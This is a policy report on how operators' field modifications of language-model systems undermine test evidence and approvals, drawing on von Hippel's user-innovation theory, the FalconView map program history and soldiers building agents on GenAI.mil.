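# Keeping oversight of AI systems that operators keep modifying in the field

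## What an approval covers and how users change a system afterwards

Before fielding an AI system, an organisation normally tests it, and an official then approves its use by accepting the risk. The test results and the approval both refer to the system as it was then. Its operators (the people or units that use it, rather than the company or office that built or bought it) can often change it later without writing code. They rewrite its instructions, give it other documents to read, connect it to other software or use it for a different job. Many of these changes are sensible, and some make the system far more useful. After enough of them, though, the operators are using a system that nobody has tested, under an approval that still looks valid.

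### What the approval fixes

Engineers call the tested and authorised version of a system its baseline. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *baseline configuration* as a documented set of specifications that reviewers have agreed on at one point in time and that can be changed only through a change control procedure. "Approved configuration" means the same thing.

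For a system built on a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a request), the approved configuration has at least seven parts. Five are technical: the model version, the standing instructions the model receives ahead of every request, the data sources it may consult, the tools it may call (such as a database query or an email client), and the hardware it runs on. The other two are the people who may use the system and the tasks they may use it for. Hardware matters because developers may compress a model to fit a smaller machine. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI in the US military, tells evaluators to allow for the effects of compression. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations,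 asks developers to write down the expected use, the scope of operations and the foreseeable misuse along with the architecture.

Test results apply to this combination and not to the model alone, because the parts interact. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks for AI agents, which are language models that use instructions, data and tools to carry out a task in several steps. The software that holds an agent together is called a scaffold or harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects leaderboard results in which only the harness changed. In one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 per cent of the programming tasks with a standard scaffold and 55.4 per cent with another.

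Changing the scaffold affects some models more than others. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a corrected edition of that benchmark, tested three models under the same three scaffolds. The gap between a model's best and worst scores was 0.9 points for one, 1.7 for another and 7.5 for the third. The first two solved about 96 per cent of the tasks or more, which left little room for variation, so their small gaps are weaker evidence of stability than they seem. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that a new scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without improving its overall score. This matters more to a tester, because a unit that changes its setup and sees the same average may have acquired a different set of failures. None of these benchmarks resembles military work, so they cannot show how large the effect would be in a headquarters, but they do show that nobody should assume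 it is zero.

Testers of ordinary machines reason from the conditions they tried to the ones in between. An aircraft that flies well at two altitudes will probably fly well halfway between them, and testers can use physics to predict the exceptions, such as those near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that this reasoning fails for machine learning because small changes in input can produce abrupt changes in output, and in most cases no theory predicts where. Being almost the same as the tested version is therefore much weaker evidence of how an AI system will behave than of how an aircraft will.

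### How a system comes to be approved

Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the system, to find faults and check it against its specification. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, this testing should also describe risks and worst cases as well as average performance, since machine learning models can do well on average but occasionally do very badly.

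Operational testing comes closer to actual use because typical users carry out realistic work while testers assess whether the system helps them accomplish the mission. The Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), a set of briefing slides, adds realistic adversaries to this description. The manual on operational testing requires evaluators to examine the model together with the other models, components and people it will work with. Generative AI systems, including language models, are the easiest for users to alter, but the manual as issued in December 2024 does not apply to them because the procedures were not yet mature.

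A regression test repeats earlier tests after a change, using inputs with recorded results, to check that what worked before still works. It is good at catching breakage, but it does not test whatever the change added.

NIST's *authorization to operate* entry defines the term as a senior official's decision to let an information system run and to explicitly accept the risk to the agency and to others, based on agreed security and privacy controls. This is a decision about risk, not a test result, so an official could properly sign an authorization for an assistant that summarises badly but securely. A system may also inherit some of its controls from the platform that hosts it. Inherited approval goes further, because a tool that somebody builds inside an approved platform counts as approved without its own review. GovCIO Media's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway* reports that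 the Pentagon is reworking its authorization process, with reciprocity as a founding principle. Under reciprocity, other offices accept an authorization that one office has granted.

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated configuration. Kapusta and colleagues begin the main claim of every assurance case with the words "while operating within its defined scope". ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the British Ministry of Defence's safety guidance, likewise defines a safety case as an argument that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". Under either definition, an operator can take a system outside its assurance case without changing the system itself.

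### Six kinds of operator modification

An operator modification is a change that users, rather than the supplier, make to a fielded system or to what it is used for. The six kinds below run roughly from light to heavy. A heavier change puts more of the original evidence in doubt, regardless of how much effort it takes.

An operator may edit the system's standing instructions, perhaps to get shorter answers or a different format. The tester then no longer knows whether the model still does what the old instructions ensured, such as citing a source for each statement or admitting that a record is missing. If the old and new instructions conflict, the tester cannot tell which the model will follow.

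When someone adds new reference data, such as a folder of documents or a live feed, the error rate on that material is unknown, because the measured rate came from other material with different abbreviations and gaps. The effect on old questions is also unknown, because the model may now draw its answers from the wrong folder. The new documents may also contain information that some users have no right to see. The Department of Defense's manual lists new data, new data feeds and new sensors among the reasons to measure a system's performance again.

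**A new tool connection** can let a system send messages or change a database. An error can then do more than put a wrong sentence on a screen, and the tester can no longer put an upper limit on the harm it can do. Extra tools can also make the system worse at its existing work, because they give it more ways to go about a task. Zhang and colleagues cite a company whose agent's success rate on a set of tasks rose from 80 to 100 per cent when its developers cut its tools from fifteen to two.

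**Combination with other models or agents.** In this kind of change, one model's output becomes another's input. Testing the two models separately does not show whether the second corrects the first one's errors or builds on them. Testers use the term "emergent behaviour" for behaviour of the combined system that they could not readily have predicted from its parts. Even a modest addition can matter. In the leaderboard results that Zhang and colleagues report, adding one search agent raised scores by about two points, enough to reverse the order of two leading models.

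**Retraining or a swapped component.** A unit may train the model further on its own records, or replace it with another model that fits its computers better. Every earlier measurement of behaviour then describes a model that is no longer in use. Even repeating the original training does not make those measurements reliable again, since the same data can yield different models on different runs. The earlier tests are still worth running again on the new model.

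Users can give a system a new purpose just by making a different request, without technical work or any other change. The system behaves exactly as it did in the test, but the tester still does not know whether it is good enough, because what counts as an error and how much an error matters depend on the task. Language models are easy to repurpose in this way. The Department of Defense's guidebook observes that people often use generative models for purposes quite different from those of their training, and that testers may have to find out which other tasks a model is reliable for. ASEMS treats a changed role, a new activity and use beyond the original design intent as grounds for revising a safety case, just as it does structural modifications.

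### Changes that do not come from the operator

Suppliers change fielded systems too. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists model updates, retraining, data refreshes, scaffolding updates and new tool integrations as changes that can each invalidate earlier evidence, and any of these could come from a supplier. But a supplier usually has a test team, a version number and a contract, while a sergeant who rewrites a prompt may have none of these.

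When a supplier's update goes through change control, the approved configuration changes along with the system. An operator's unrecorded change alters the system without updating the approved configuration. The growing gap between the two is called configuration drift. Supplier updates also add to it when nobody reviews them on arrival.

In data drift, the system stays the same while the world around it changes. For example, the battalion receives a new type of vehicle, and the fault reports fill up with part names that did not appear in testing. Distinguishing the two kinds of drift is useful because they leave different traces. A monitor for unusual inputs may catch the new vehicle but will miss a rewritten instruction, because the inputs look the same. Comparing the current settings with the approved ones will catch the rewritten instruction but miss the new vehicle.

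An AI system's configuration can keep changing after approval, as long as each piece of evidence is labelled with the version it applies to. Without a record of what an earlier test covered, nobody can tell what has changed since or which results to doubt. The Pentagon testing office's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* page calls fixed configurations for testing "a thing of the past" and recommends testing that continues after fielding. This comes close to saying that constantly changing systems have no real approved configuration, but continued testing still needs a recorded version to compare against.

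### A hypothetical maintenance assistant

In a hypothetical example, a battalion has an assistant built on a language model, approved to summarise the battalion's maintenance records each week for the maintenance officer. It can read only those records and has no other tools, and only the maintenance staff use it. Before approval, testers established that the summaries matched the records, that users saw only records they were entitled to see, that the assistant could not alter or send anything, and that the officer caught most errors by checking summaries against the records.

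A clerk then gives the system the personnel files so that it can explain which repairs are late because no mechanic is available. Some months later, a signals sergeant connects it to the messaging system, and its summaries go straight to the company commanders. Finally, a staff officer asks it to rank the companies by readiness.

| Original test result | After the personnel files | After the messaging link | After the readiness ranking |
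|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries match the records | Probably holds for maintenance entries, pending a regression test; unknown for personnel entries | The same, pending another regression test | May hold for each sentence; says nothing about the ranking |
| Users see only what they may see | Holds for maintenance records only | No longer applies: the readers are new | No longer applies |
| The assistant cannot alter or send anything | Holds | No longer applies | No longer applies |
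| The officer catches most errors | Holds for maintenance entries only | Holds only if the officer reads each message before it goes | No longer applies: no record contains the right ranking |

The messaging link adds more risk than the table's third row suggests. A wrong summary used to reach one person, who had the records to hand and habitually checked them, but now it reaches several commanders who have neither the records nor the habit. The ranking is the hardest step to notice, because nobody installed anything. Its order can mislead even if every fact in it is correct, because a company that logs each small fault will look less ready than one that hardly logs any. The original testers had no reason to look for that problem, and repeating all their tests would not reveal it.

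Each of the three people made a small, defensible change, and none of them decided to build a system for judging units. Whoever is responsible for the assistant now has to ask whether it is still safe enough for what it does, which is a question of assurance. They also face a question of oversight, which is whether anyone can see what the assistant has become and stop it. The Department of Defense's guidebook requires this under the name "governable", meaning that the forces using a system can detect unintended consequences and switch it off. If a commander acts on a bad ranking, somebody has to answer for it, whether that is the clerk, the sergeant, the staff officer, the supplier or the official who signed the authorization. That is a question of accountability, which the guidebook says plainly is not for testers.

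## Why users modify their tools, and the case of FalconView

The three people who changed the battalion's maintenance assistant wanted their own work to go better. None of them worked for its supplier or stood to earn money from the change. Management scholars use the term user innovation when people develop or modify a product because they expect to gain from using it rather than selling it. Eric von Hippel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed the best-known theory of user innovation from civilian cases such as sports equipment and software. In *War Upon the Map* (2006), Jon Lindsay, a former naval officer then writing a doctorate at MIT, tested the theory on a military case. He chose FalconView, a digital map program that American pilots started outside the official programme for such software.

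### Who innovates, and why

*Democratizing Innovation* (von Hippel, 2005) explains innovation by who expects to benefit from it. A manufacturer profits from a new product only by selling it, so it needs enough buyers to cover the cost of development, while a user benefits as soon as one copy works. People with a need that few others share therefore tend to develop the product themselves. A firm can be a manufacturer of one product and a user of another. Boeing manufactures aircraft but uses machine tools, so when it improves a metal-forming machine for its own factory, it innovates as a user.

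Von Hippel argues that users modify tools themselves, rather than telling the manufacturer what to build, because the relevant knowledge is "sticky", meaning hard to transfer from the place where it arose. A developer has to combine knowledge of the need and its setting, which users have, with knowledge of how to build a solution, which manufacturers have. Each side works mostly with what it already knows, so users tend to invent new functions, while manufacturers tend to improve functions that everybody already recognises. Retailers, for instance, devised new approaches to managing stock, and the makers of stock-management equipment refined the equipment. Stickiness also means that users can lack knowledge that others have. The sergeant who connected the maintenance assistant to the messaging system knew what the company commanders needed, but probably didn't know that the testers had relied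 on the assistant being unable to send anything.

A user could also hire a specialist firm, but the firm has interests of its own. Von Hippel gives the example of a climber who wants a boot that fits an unusual technique. The bootmaker would rather use the materials and methods it already has, even if the boot then fits less well. In von Hippel's model, a user firm with a unique need always does better to develop the product itself, while a manufacturer can do it most cheaply once some number *n* of firms want the same thing. When more than one but fewer than *n* firms share a need, no manufacturer may find the job worthwhile, and several users may each pay to develop the same product. Von Hippel counts this as wasted effort. It also makes more work for whoever oversees a fielded system, because five units with the same need may produce five different modifications.

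Von Hippel calls users who innovate "lead users". They meet a need before most others do and expect to benefit greatly from a solution. In one sample of 30 innovating users, each extra point on an index of these traits was associated with 0.57 more points on a scale of the innovation's market appeal. The index accounted for about 28 per cent of the variation in appeal, so most of the variation has other causes.

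Lead users also tend to give their work away, which surprised researchers, since others get for free what the inventor paid to develop. Von Hippel explains that such innovations rarely stay secret for long, and that inventors who share them gain a reputation and benefit from other people's improvements. In 1978 windsurfers in Hawaii kept flying off their boards in mid-jump. Larry Stanley remembered a small experimental board with footstraps that the group had built earlier, and began using it for jumps. Within a day or two, some of the ten or so people who sailed with him had fitted various kinds of straps to their own boards. Colleagues can copy a bad modification just as quickly, and people can have the same motives for sharing it before anyone has tested it.

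In the last step of the theory, as Lindsay describes it, manufacturers take over production once users' needs are well understood and a market is visible. But users may keep the lead indefinitely if they and manufacturers still find it expensive to deal with each other. Lindsay suspected that this was true of software, because software contracts are notoriously hard to write.

### How common modification is

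In the fields researchers have studied, between 10 and nearly 40 per cent of users develop or modify products, according to von Hippel. About half of the underlying studies were not designed to measure a representative rate, so the range is a rough guide and does not support an estimate for soldiers. BBVA OpenMind's *Innovation by Users* adds large surveys of process innovation in Canada and the Netherlands, which cover many industries rather than a few inventive hobbies. It also cites von Hippel's earlier finding that users developed about 80 per cent of the most important innovations in scientific instruments. In Britain, von Hippel, Jeroen de Jong and Steven Flowers found that consumers spent twice as much as companies on developing and adapting products, according to InnovationManagement's *Eric von Hippel on Innovation* (2011).

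The example closest to a fielded computer system is Apache, a web server program whose code anyone may legally change. Nikolaus Franke and von Hippel studied a sample of users of its security features and found that their needs varied widely, and that many would have paid a good deal for software that met their needs exactly. Nineteen per cent of the users had modified Apache to suit themselves, and they were significantly more satisfied than the rest.

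That result supports the claim that users know what they want, but it is much weaker evidence about safety. An administrator can be satisfied with a security setting that lets intruders in. The people who modified the program may also have been more skilled to begin with, which could account for some of their satisfaction. Four in five users in the sample changed nothing, although the code was open to them and many wanted something different. Evidently, they also needed skill and time. Language models greatly reduce that requirement, since users can now write clear instructions to make changes that used to require code.

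### Toolkits and the solution space

Some manufacturers have responded by helping their customers innovate. They provide what von Hippel calls a toolkit, a set of design tools that customers can use to make their own versions of a product within limits the manufacturer sets. The manufacturer first divides the design work according to who has the knowledge it requires. Makers of custom computer chips, for example, standardised the transistors, which require knowledge of fabrication, and let customers design the connections between them, which require knowledge of what the chip is for. A pizzeria divides the work in the same way when it standardises the dough and sauce and lets customers choose the toppings.

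In von Hippel's account, a good toolkit has five attributes. It lets users try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. Its range of possible designs includes the ones they want. It lets them work in terms they already know, without much training. It has a library of standard parts, so they don't have to design everything from scratch. The manufacturer can produce the finished design without reworking it. This last attribute was decisive when Nestlé's food service division developed sauces for restaurant chains. Chefs had been using kitchen ingredients to create recipes that a factory could not reproduce. When Nestlé gave them samples of its factory-processed ingredients, development time fell from 26 weeks to 3.

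Von Hippel calls the range of designs that a production system permits its *solution space*. It tends to be large when users combine basic building blocks and small when they choose from a list of ready-made options. The chip toolkit allows anything from a dishwasher controller to a new kind of computer, whereas a car buyer picks an engine and a colour. An AI assistant has a small solution space if users choose from five report formats, and a very large one if they can type any instruction, because testers could try only a tiny fraction of the possible instructions.

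Von Hippel explains the limits of a solution space by cost, not safety. A manufacturer can produce a design cheaply if it needs only small adjustments to existing machinery. An organisation that wants to use a toolkit for oversight has to limit the solution space to designs whose behaviour it has evidence about, which may not be the ones that are easy to make. The trial-and-error feature also helps only with faults that the user can notice. Von Hippel imagines an employee who sets a telephone system to send every call of a certain type to Joe, tries it and finds that Joe gets too many calls. If Joe had no right to hear what the callers were saying, the trial would not reveal it.

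Toolkits have commercial limits as well. They suit a supplier best when one general approach can serve many different needs, since someone has to pay to build in the design rules. They are a poor fit for products that need the highest achievable performance, because skilled human designers still did better than automated rules when von Hippel wrote. And many users will ignore a toolkit because their need is too slight to justify the effort.

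### Pilots with hobby computers

Before a flight, a military crew has to find charts, check frequencies, compute fuel and prepare cards to carry in the cockpit. For a strike mission, the crew also has to plan for weapons, refuelling, enemy air defences and coordination with other aircraft. In the 1970s crews did all this on paper, tracing turns around coins and measuring distances with string. The arithmetic was tedious but standardised, so it suited the small computers that went on sale from 1977.

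Lindsay reconstructed what followed from documents and interviews with the main participants. In 1981 two A-10 pilots and electronics hobbyists, Captains Jake Thorn and Jerry Fleming, were writing programs on a TRS-80, a cheap home computer. General Wilbur Creech, who led Tactical Air Command, the part of the Air Force that ran its fighter squadrons, met them on a visit and asked, "Can you flight plan on that thing?" Thorn said yes and promised a demonstration within a month, although the program didn't exist yet. The demonstration impressed the generals enough that Creech arranged for every squadron in the command to have a small computer.

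Crews began exchanging home-made programs on floppy disks as they travelled between bases. The most successful was FPLAN, which Thorn and Fleming wrote in 1983 with Captain J. C. Thompson. It calculated routes and fuel, but crews valued it mainly for its database of navigation coordinates and radio frequencies, which its authors kept up to date. The officers' wives typed in each update by hand, and the authors mailed copies to a growing list of colleagues. Soon squadrons across the Air Force and the Air National Guard, its part-time reserve, relied on volunteers to keep their flight-planning data accurate.

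The Air Force was meanwhile buying official planning computers. The second model, the Mission Support System II of 1986, was the size of a refrigerator and took four people to lift. Crews avoided it when they could, but it had functions that FPLAN lacked, including some of the first digital maps. Crews of newer F-16s needed it because those jets had onboard computers that helped with navigation and weapons delivery. The computers took data from a cartridge that crews plugged into the jet, and only the official machine could fill that cartridge on the ground.

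The official machine suited Air National Guard squadrons worst of all, because they were low on the list for new equipment and had to be able to move. Two Guard majors, Walter Sobczyk and Robert Sandford, decided to build a device that would let an ordinary personal computer load the cartridge. They made the first prototype from wood at Hill Air Force Base in Ogden, Utah, and called it the Ogden Data Device. The base's logistics centre refined the design, and together with FPLAN it soon did most of what F-16 crews needed.

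When regular squadrons also began using the device, Tactical Air Command objected that it was unsafe and threatened the official system. Crews found it more reliable than the official system, and squadron commanders ignored the objection. Lindsay cites no trial that compared the two systems. The source for the crews' opinion is John Pyles, the engineer who later led the programming of FalconView, while headquarters had an expensive product to defend. The two sides may not have disagreed about the facts. Crews call a loader reliable if it works whenever they need it, but such a loader can still, on rare occasions, write a wrong value into an aircraft's computer. Crews would be slow to discover such a fault, and a planned test might find it sooner.

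This was the closest the pilots' software came to a dispute over weapons. Lindsay lists weapon-delivery errors among the risks that justify formal testing in aviation, but the disputes the paper describes are about cartridges, maps, networks and money.

### From the Georgia Tech contract to the other services

The 1991 Gulf War made the shortage of planning machines obvious. Squadrons with an official computer typically had one for two dozen jets, and planning a mission took at least six to eight hours. The Air Force responded with a larger programme, the Air Force Mission Support System, meant for fighters, bombers, transports, tankers and special operations aircraft. Sandford, by then on the Guard's staff, expected it to arrive late and be too heavy to move. He wanted one laptop to display maps, plan the route and load the cartridge.

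Sandford found unspent money at the end of the budget year and an interested engineer, Pyles, at the Georgia Tech Research Institute, the university's non-profit research arm. Pyles would have preferred more powerful machines, but Sandford insisted on ordinary personal computers, which were slow but improving quickly. The September 1993 contract, worth about 475,000 dollars, described the product as a simulation system so that the Guard could add it to an existing army contract for simulation software and skip months of procedure. F-16 crews received a tested version the following June.

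FalconView imitates a traditional map board, with separate transparent overlays for terrain, threats and the planned route. Sandford limited the first version to the F-16, on the principle "do only 80%, but do it perfect". Pyles controlled the design and a small team wrote the code. Sandford, who still flew regularly, set the priorities and sometimes wrote a rough program to show the engineers an idea. Lindsay notes that this was not pure user innovation, since paid engineers did the programming. Users contributed sticky knowledge, which is hard to transfer to outsiders, while a permanent team provided continuity as officers came and went on short postings.

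Managers of the official programme tried to limit FalconView. They demanded that pilots should not be able to alter a route on its map, and the next version let pilots do so. They demanded that it should not let users draw enemy threats, a function that was classified on the official system, and the version after that included it. The developers argued, reasonably, that a tool for drawing a circle round a missile site is not secret, even if the location of the site is. But they settled the question by releasing the software, without asking a security authority to agree. They were informal in less serious ways too. Somebody put a copy of the video game *Doom* on the disc with version 1.0, and it stayed there for three years, until an intelligence officer telephoned because security managers were blocking the installation.

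By 1997 FalconView had an estimated 13,000 users. In 1996 an Air Force jet had flown into a hillside in Croatia, killing everyone on board, including the US Secretary of Commerce. Investigators thought FalconView's moving map might have prevented the crash. The Air Force then required the program on aircraft carrying distinguished visitors, but did not adopt it as an official planning system until 1997. The adoption followed a meeting of generals at the Pentagon, where the director of the rival program was removed from the job.

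The Navy's official planner was, if anything, less popular. Major John Bennett, a Marine pilot in the Navy's own mission planning office, mailed hundreds of FalconView discs to aviators before the Navy had certified the program. Network managers who deleted one copy would later find several more. Bennett also drafted glowing evaluations for units to send up the chain of command, and called the result "somewhere between a cult and a virus". The Navy approved its own distribution in 1998. A Georgia Tech white paper, *Department Of Defense Usage of FalconView*, likewise describes early copies passing from user to user, and dates the first Army release to 2002.

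Georgia Tech later counted more than 20,000 FalconView users and quoted one whose planning time had fallen from four and a half hours to 20 minutes. That figure is one enthusiast's estimate, published in the developer's own publicity, but the program had spread informally to thousands of users before the Air Force adopted it as a planning system, which also suggests that users found it helpful. Firefighters, customs officers and foreign air forces used it too, and Georgia Tech Research Institute's *The Bird's Eye* (2014) shows that it was still being used and upgraded after twenty years.

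### Twenty million dollars against a billion

The services responded to this success by starting another official programme, the Joint Mission Planning System of 1998, which was to replace FalconView and serve the aviators of every service. Lindsay estimated that all versions of FalconView from 1993 to 2006 cost about 20 million dollars, and expected the successor to cost well over 1 billion in its first decade. By early 2006, six years after the planned date, the new system still had no certified version in operation.

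A ratio of fifty to one overstates the advantage of user development. The successor had a much wider task, including support for advanced aircraft that could not fly without it, and Lindsay concedes that FalconView's design was not ready for all of it. FalconView also used digital maps that the government had already paid to produce for other systems. The fairest figure in the paper may be from Thorn, who ran the successor programme until 2002. He estimated that FalconView's way of working could have delivered everything the new system was meant to do for 200 million dollars, which is still a fifth of the successor's price or less. The successor's managers seem to have partly accepted this in 2003, when the contractor's map software had so many problems that they paid Georgia Tech to adapt FalconView's.

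Lindsay had used FalconView in the Navy and had helped improve another unofficial program, so he was not a neutral observer. Most of the evidence comes from people who built or promoted such software. Several of them, especially Thorn, had also managed the official systems, which makes their complaints about those systems more credible.

### What the theory leaves out

Lindsay concludes that von Hippel's theory explains most of the case. Cheap computers lowered the cost of innovation, new aircraft and new wars increased the need for it, and the pilots who first felt that need wrote programs and gave them away. But von Hippel's users were private citizens and company employees, while a soldier works in a hierarchy that can forbid a program and on a network that other people depend on. Lindsay compares user development with formal procurement and finds serious faults in both.

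| | User development | Formal procurement |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the job | First-hand, though much of it unwritten | Second-hand, from written requirements that go out of date |
| Speed and cost | Cheap, with small improvements at once | Slow and expensive to coordinate, but able to support very large projects |
| Security and reliability | Risks to other people on the same network | Testing, certification and control of configurations |
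| Upkeep | Little documentation or training, and inventors who move on | Support for as long as the system is in service |

Private gain and shared harm diverge most in security. A badly written program can corrupt data that other units rely on or open a network to an intruder, and its author will bear little of the loss. Von Hippel's central variable, the innovator's expected gain, doesn't include losses to others, so a modification can be worthwhile for the unit that makes it but do the force as a whole more harm than good.

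These programs are poorly maintained for more ordinary reasons. Officers stay in a post for two years at most, and their superiors judge them on flying, not programming. Writing a manual brings none of the fun or immediate benefit of writing the program. Rotation spreads a program to new bases, but it also takes the only person who understands it away from the old one.

A local manager who allows an uncertified program takes the blame if it leaks secrets or corrupts data. Once an official agency certifies the program, the agency carries that risk. Both therefore have reason to refuse, because a single breach is conspicuous while the benefits of experimenting are spread thinly over many people. Lindsay expects this to produce too much caution. Too little caution is also possible after approval, because a local manager who no longer carries the risk has less reason to ask how the program has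 changed since.

The programme offices made these arguments against FalconView, complaining that it lacked proper testing, review and version control. Lindsay replies that its wide adoption suggested otherwise, but adoption is weak evidence here. It shows that crews found the program useful and seldom noticed it failing, but not whether anyone had checked its security. A 1998 Carnegie Mellon review, commissioned by the Air Force's own procurement centre, judged the software well designed but advised against making it the official system because it depended too much on particular people.

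That judgement became partly self-fulfilling. Pyles and the officer managing the project knew that the program's internal structure needed a thorough revision, which would cost perhaps a few million dollars. But the money for new development had gone to the successor, whose supporters resisted spending any on the program it was due to replace. Customers funded FalconView through small payments for particular new features, mostly under 200,000 dollars each, and none wanted to pay for the structural revision.

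### Whether FalconView is typical

Lindsay thinks that most military user inventions fall out of use when their inventor transfers, though nobody has counted the failures. FalconView is an exception. In its case and two others in the paper, a sponsor mattered more to survival than any test result did. In 1981 the staff of an American carrier group put together a tactical display for $25,000. It did roughly what an official system had been meant to do after a decade of development, and it soon replaced that system across the fleet. The group's commander, an admiral, later led the Navy's electronics procurement. Quiver, a database that a junior intelligence officer wrote aboard the USS *Kitty Hawk*, was also popular with its users but had no such patron. The Navy's procurement command decided to copy some of its features into an official product and wait for its supporters to move to other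 posts. FalconView had the backing of the Air National Guard, which the regular Air Force could not easily overrule.

Nina Kollars's work on the gun trucks of the Vietnam War gives an example from outside computing. After ambushes on their supply convoys, American truck crews fitted cargo trucks with improvised armour and machine guns and used them as escorts. This fits the theory well, because the people who faced the ambushes had the most to gain and could not wait for a factory. So the pattern seen with FalconView is not limited to software. Modified trucks are easier to oversee, though, because an inspector can see the armour and each new truck takes steel and labour. A program costs nothing to copy and may look like an ordinary document.

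Lindsay's later work is less admiring of what users do with information. Lindsay (2017) describes a special operations task force whose staff constantly had to repair and reconcile data that did not fit together. Each repair was a reasonable response to a practical obstacle, but the value their community already placed on raids shaped how the staff made them. Together, the repairs tended to reinforce a narrow view of the war and to favour raids over engagement with the local population. The book *Information Technology and Military Power* (2020) returns to FalconView as part of a larger question about how the everyday handling of information affects military performance. Grossman, in *Book Review Information Technology and Military Power*, notes that the book begins from the scholarship on military innovation and effectiveness, including Clausewitz's fog of war.

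The later argument corrects an optimistic reading of von Hippel. Users know their own needs best, but they may be poor judges of whether those needs serve the mission. When users improve a tool for a raid, they make raids easier to plan and the next one more likely, even if no one has decided that raids are the right policy. A security scan would not detect this problem.

### Bans, free modification and the ground between

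The Navy's network managers had something close to a ban on user modification, but it did not stop users from building their own tools. Because military networks allowed only certified programs, officers instead wrote theirs as scripts inside Microsoft Office files. Quiver contained thousands of lines of code but was officially just an Access database, so the Navy had no technical ground for forbidding it, and a check for unapproved software would not have flagged it. AI tools that soldiers now build inside approved platforms raise a similar difficulty, because only the platform is on the approved list.

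A ban that worked would also have done harm. During Operation Anaconda in Afghanistan in 2002, the staff of the air operations centre had more data on the battle than they could handle. They turned to Excel2FV, a converter that moved data from spreadsheets onto FalconView's maps. Paul Hastert, an Air Force reservist, had disguised it as a Word document because an unauthorised program stood little chance of getting onto the network. He altered it almost daily as the staff found new problems. An officer who helped manage the battle said that it "literally saved lives countless times". He may have exaggerated out of gratitude, but no formal process in Lindsay's account could have produced the converter in time or reviewed a new version nearly every day during the battle.

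Leaving users to modify their tools unsupervised also fails, but more slowly. A user's tool works, other units copy it, its author is posted elsewhere, and a later update breaks it or makes its output wrong. By then the people relying on it may not know that a colleague wrote it. Handing the tool to an official programme doesn't always solve the problem. A descendant of Quiver supported Navy SEAL operations in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, sometimes with several new versions in a week, but declined after it passed into official channels.

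FalconView avoided both outcomes for a long time through a middle course between banning modification and allowing it freely. A small permanent team looked after the core program. Officers from the units set its priorities, and one of them stayed on the Guard's staff for eight years, outlasting several opponents. From 2000 the team also published interfaces that let users attach their own programs without changing the core. This made FalconView a toolkit, and its developers could at least describe the range of changes users could make with it.

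The toolkit kept one person's experiment from damaging everyone's map, and it gave the core an owner but left the attached programs without one. A change to an interface could break tools that the developers had never heard of, and many of those tools never left the unit that made them. The team accepted that it often wouldn't know how people were using FalconView. This was mostly tolerable with a map program, because an officer still looked at the map and made the decision. It is harder to accept when the attached tool is an AI agent that can act on what it reads.

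## AI tools built by soldiers and the approvals they inherit

FalconView's developers spent years working around officials who wanted to stop them. Since late 2025, by contrast, American soldiers have been building AI tools with software from their own department, which urges them to experiment. Whatever they build counts as approved as soon as it exists.

Most of this tool-building happens on three platforms. Army Vantage, made by the data company Palantir, brings Army records together for staff to analyse. The Maven Smart System combines military data with machine learning and language models. GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon opened in December 2025, offers commercial language models to its three million military and civilian staff. At first it had only Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that two competing models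 joined it on 31 August 2026.

### Building an agent in plain English

Google launched Agent Designer on GenAI.mil on 10 March 2026, according to *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026). A user describes a job in ordinary language, a chatbot helps clarify what the user wants, and the software builds an AI agent to do it. *Launch of Agent Designer*, from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), says users need no coding experience. The agents can read various data sources, and users can share their agents with their teams "for immediate deployment". The announcement does not mention testing an agent before sharing it.

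Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) reports that the most popular agents include ones that draft after-action reports or staff estimates of what an operation would require. A person should review each draft before submitting it. Agent Designer is what von Hippel calls a toolkit, meaning that it lets users design their own products, and the range of agents they can build with it is huge.

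Some instructors teach users to build agents with a narrow scope. Highland's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd* describes a July 2026 session at an Air Force base on building an agent that answers from one authoritative document, such as the uniform regulations. Anyone who doubts an answer can check the document, and the instructors told users that they remained accountable for verifying outputs. The hope is that every squadron will get the same answer to the same question. If the agent misreads a paragraph, though, every squadron will get the same wrong answer, without the disagreements between supervisors that gave people a reason to look it up.

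### How many agents there are

A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that by mid-April 2026, about five weeks after the launch, users had built more than 103,000 agents and run them 1.1 million times. On 23 April, Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, put the number of agents at 100,000 on the record, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026).

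The larger numbers come from Google. *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a Google-sponsored page on Defense One, gives 40,000 agents in the first week and more than half a million since the launch, but cites no Pentagon statement for either figure. In late September, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) still used the April figure of 100,000.

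Google's numbers are plausible. If users built 40,000 agents in the first week and 103,000 in the first five, they were adding about 16,000 a week after the initial rush, and at that rate the total would have reached half a million in early October. But Google's marketing is careless with such figures. Another sponsored page, Google Public Sector's *Defense leaders scale agents for mission advantage*, credits GenAI.mil with 1.7 million daily users. In September, the Pentagon counted 1.7 million people who had ever used it, of whom about 500,000 used it almost every day.

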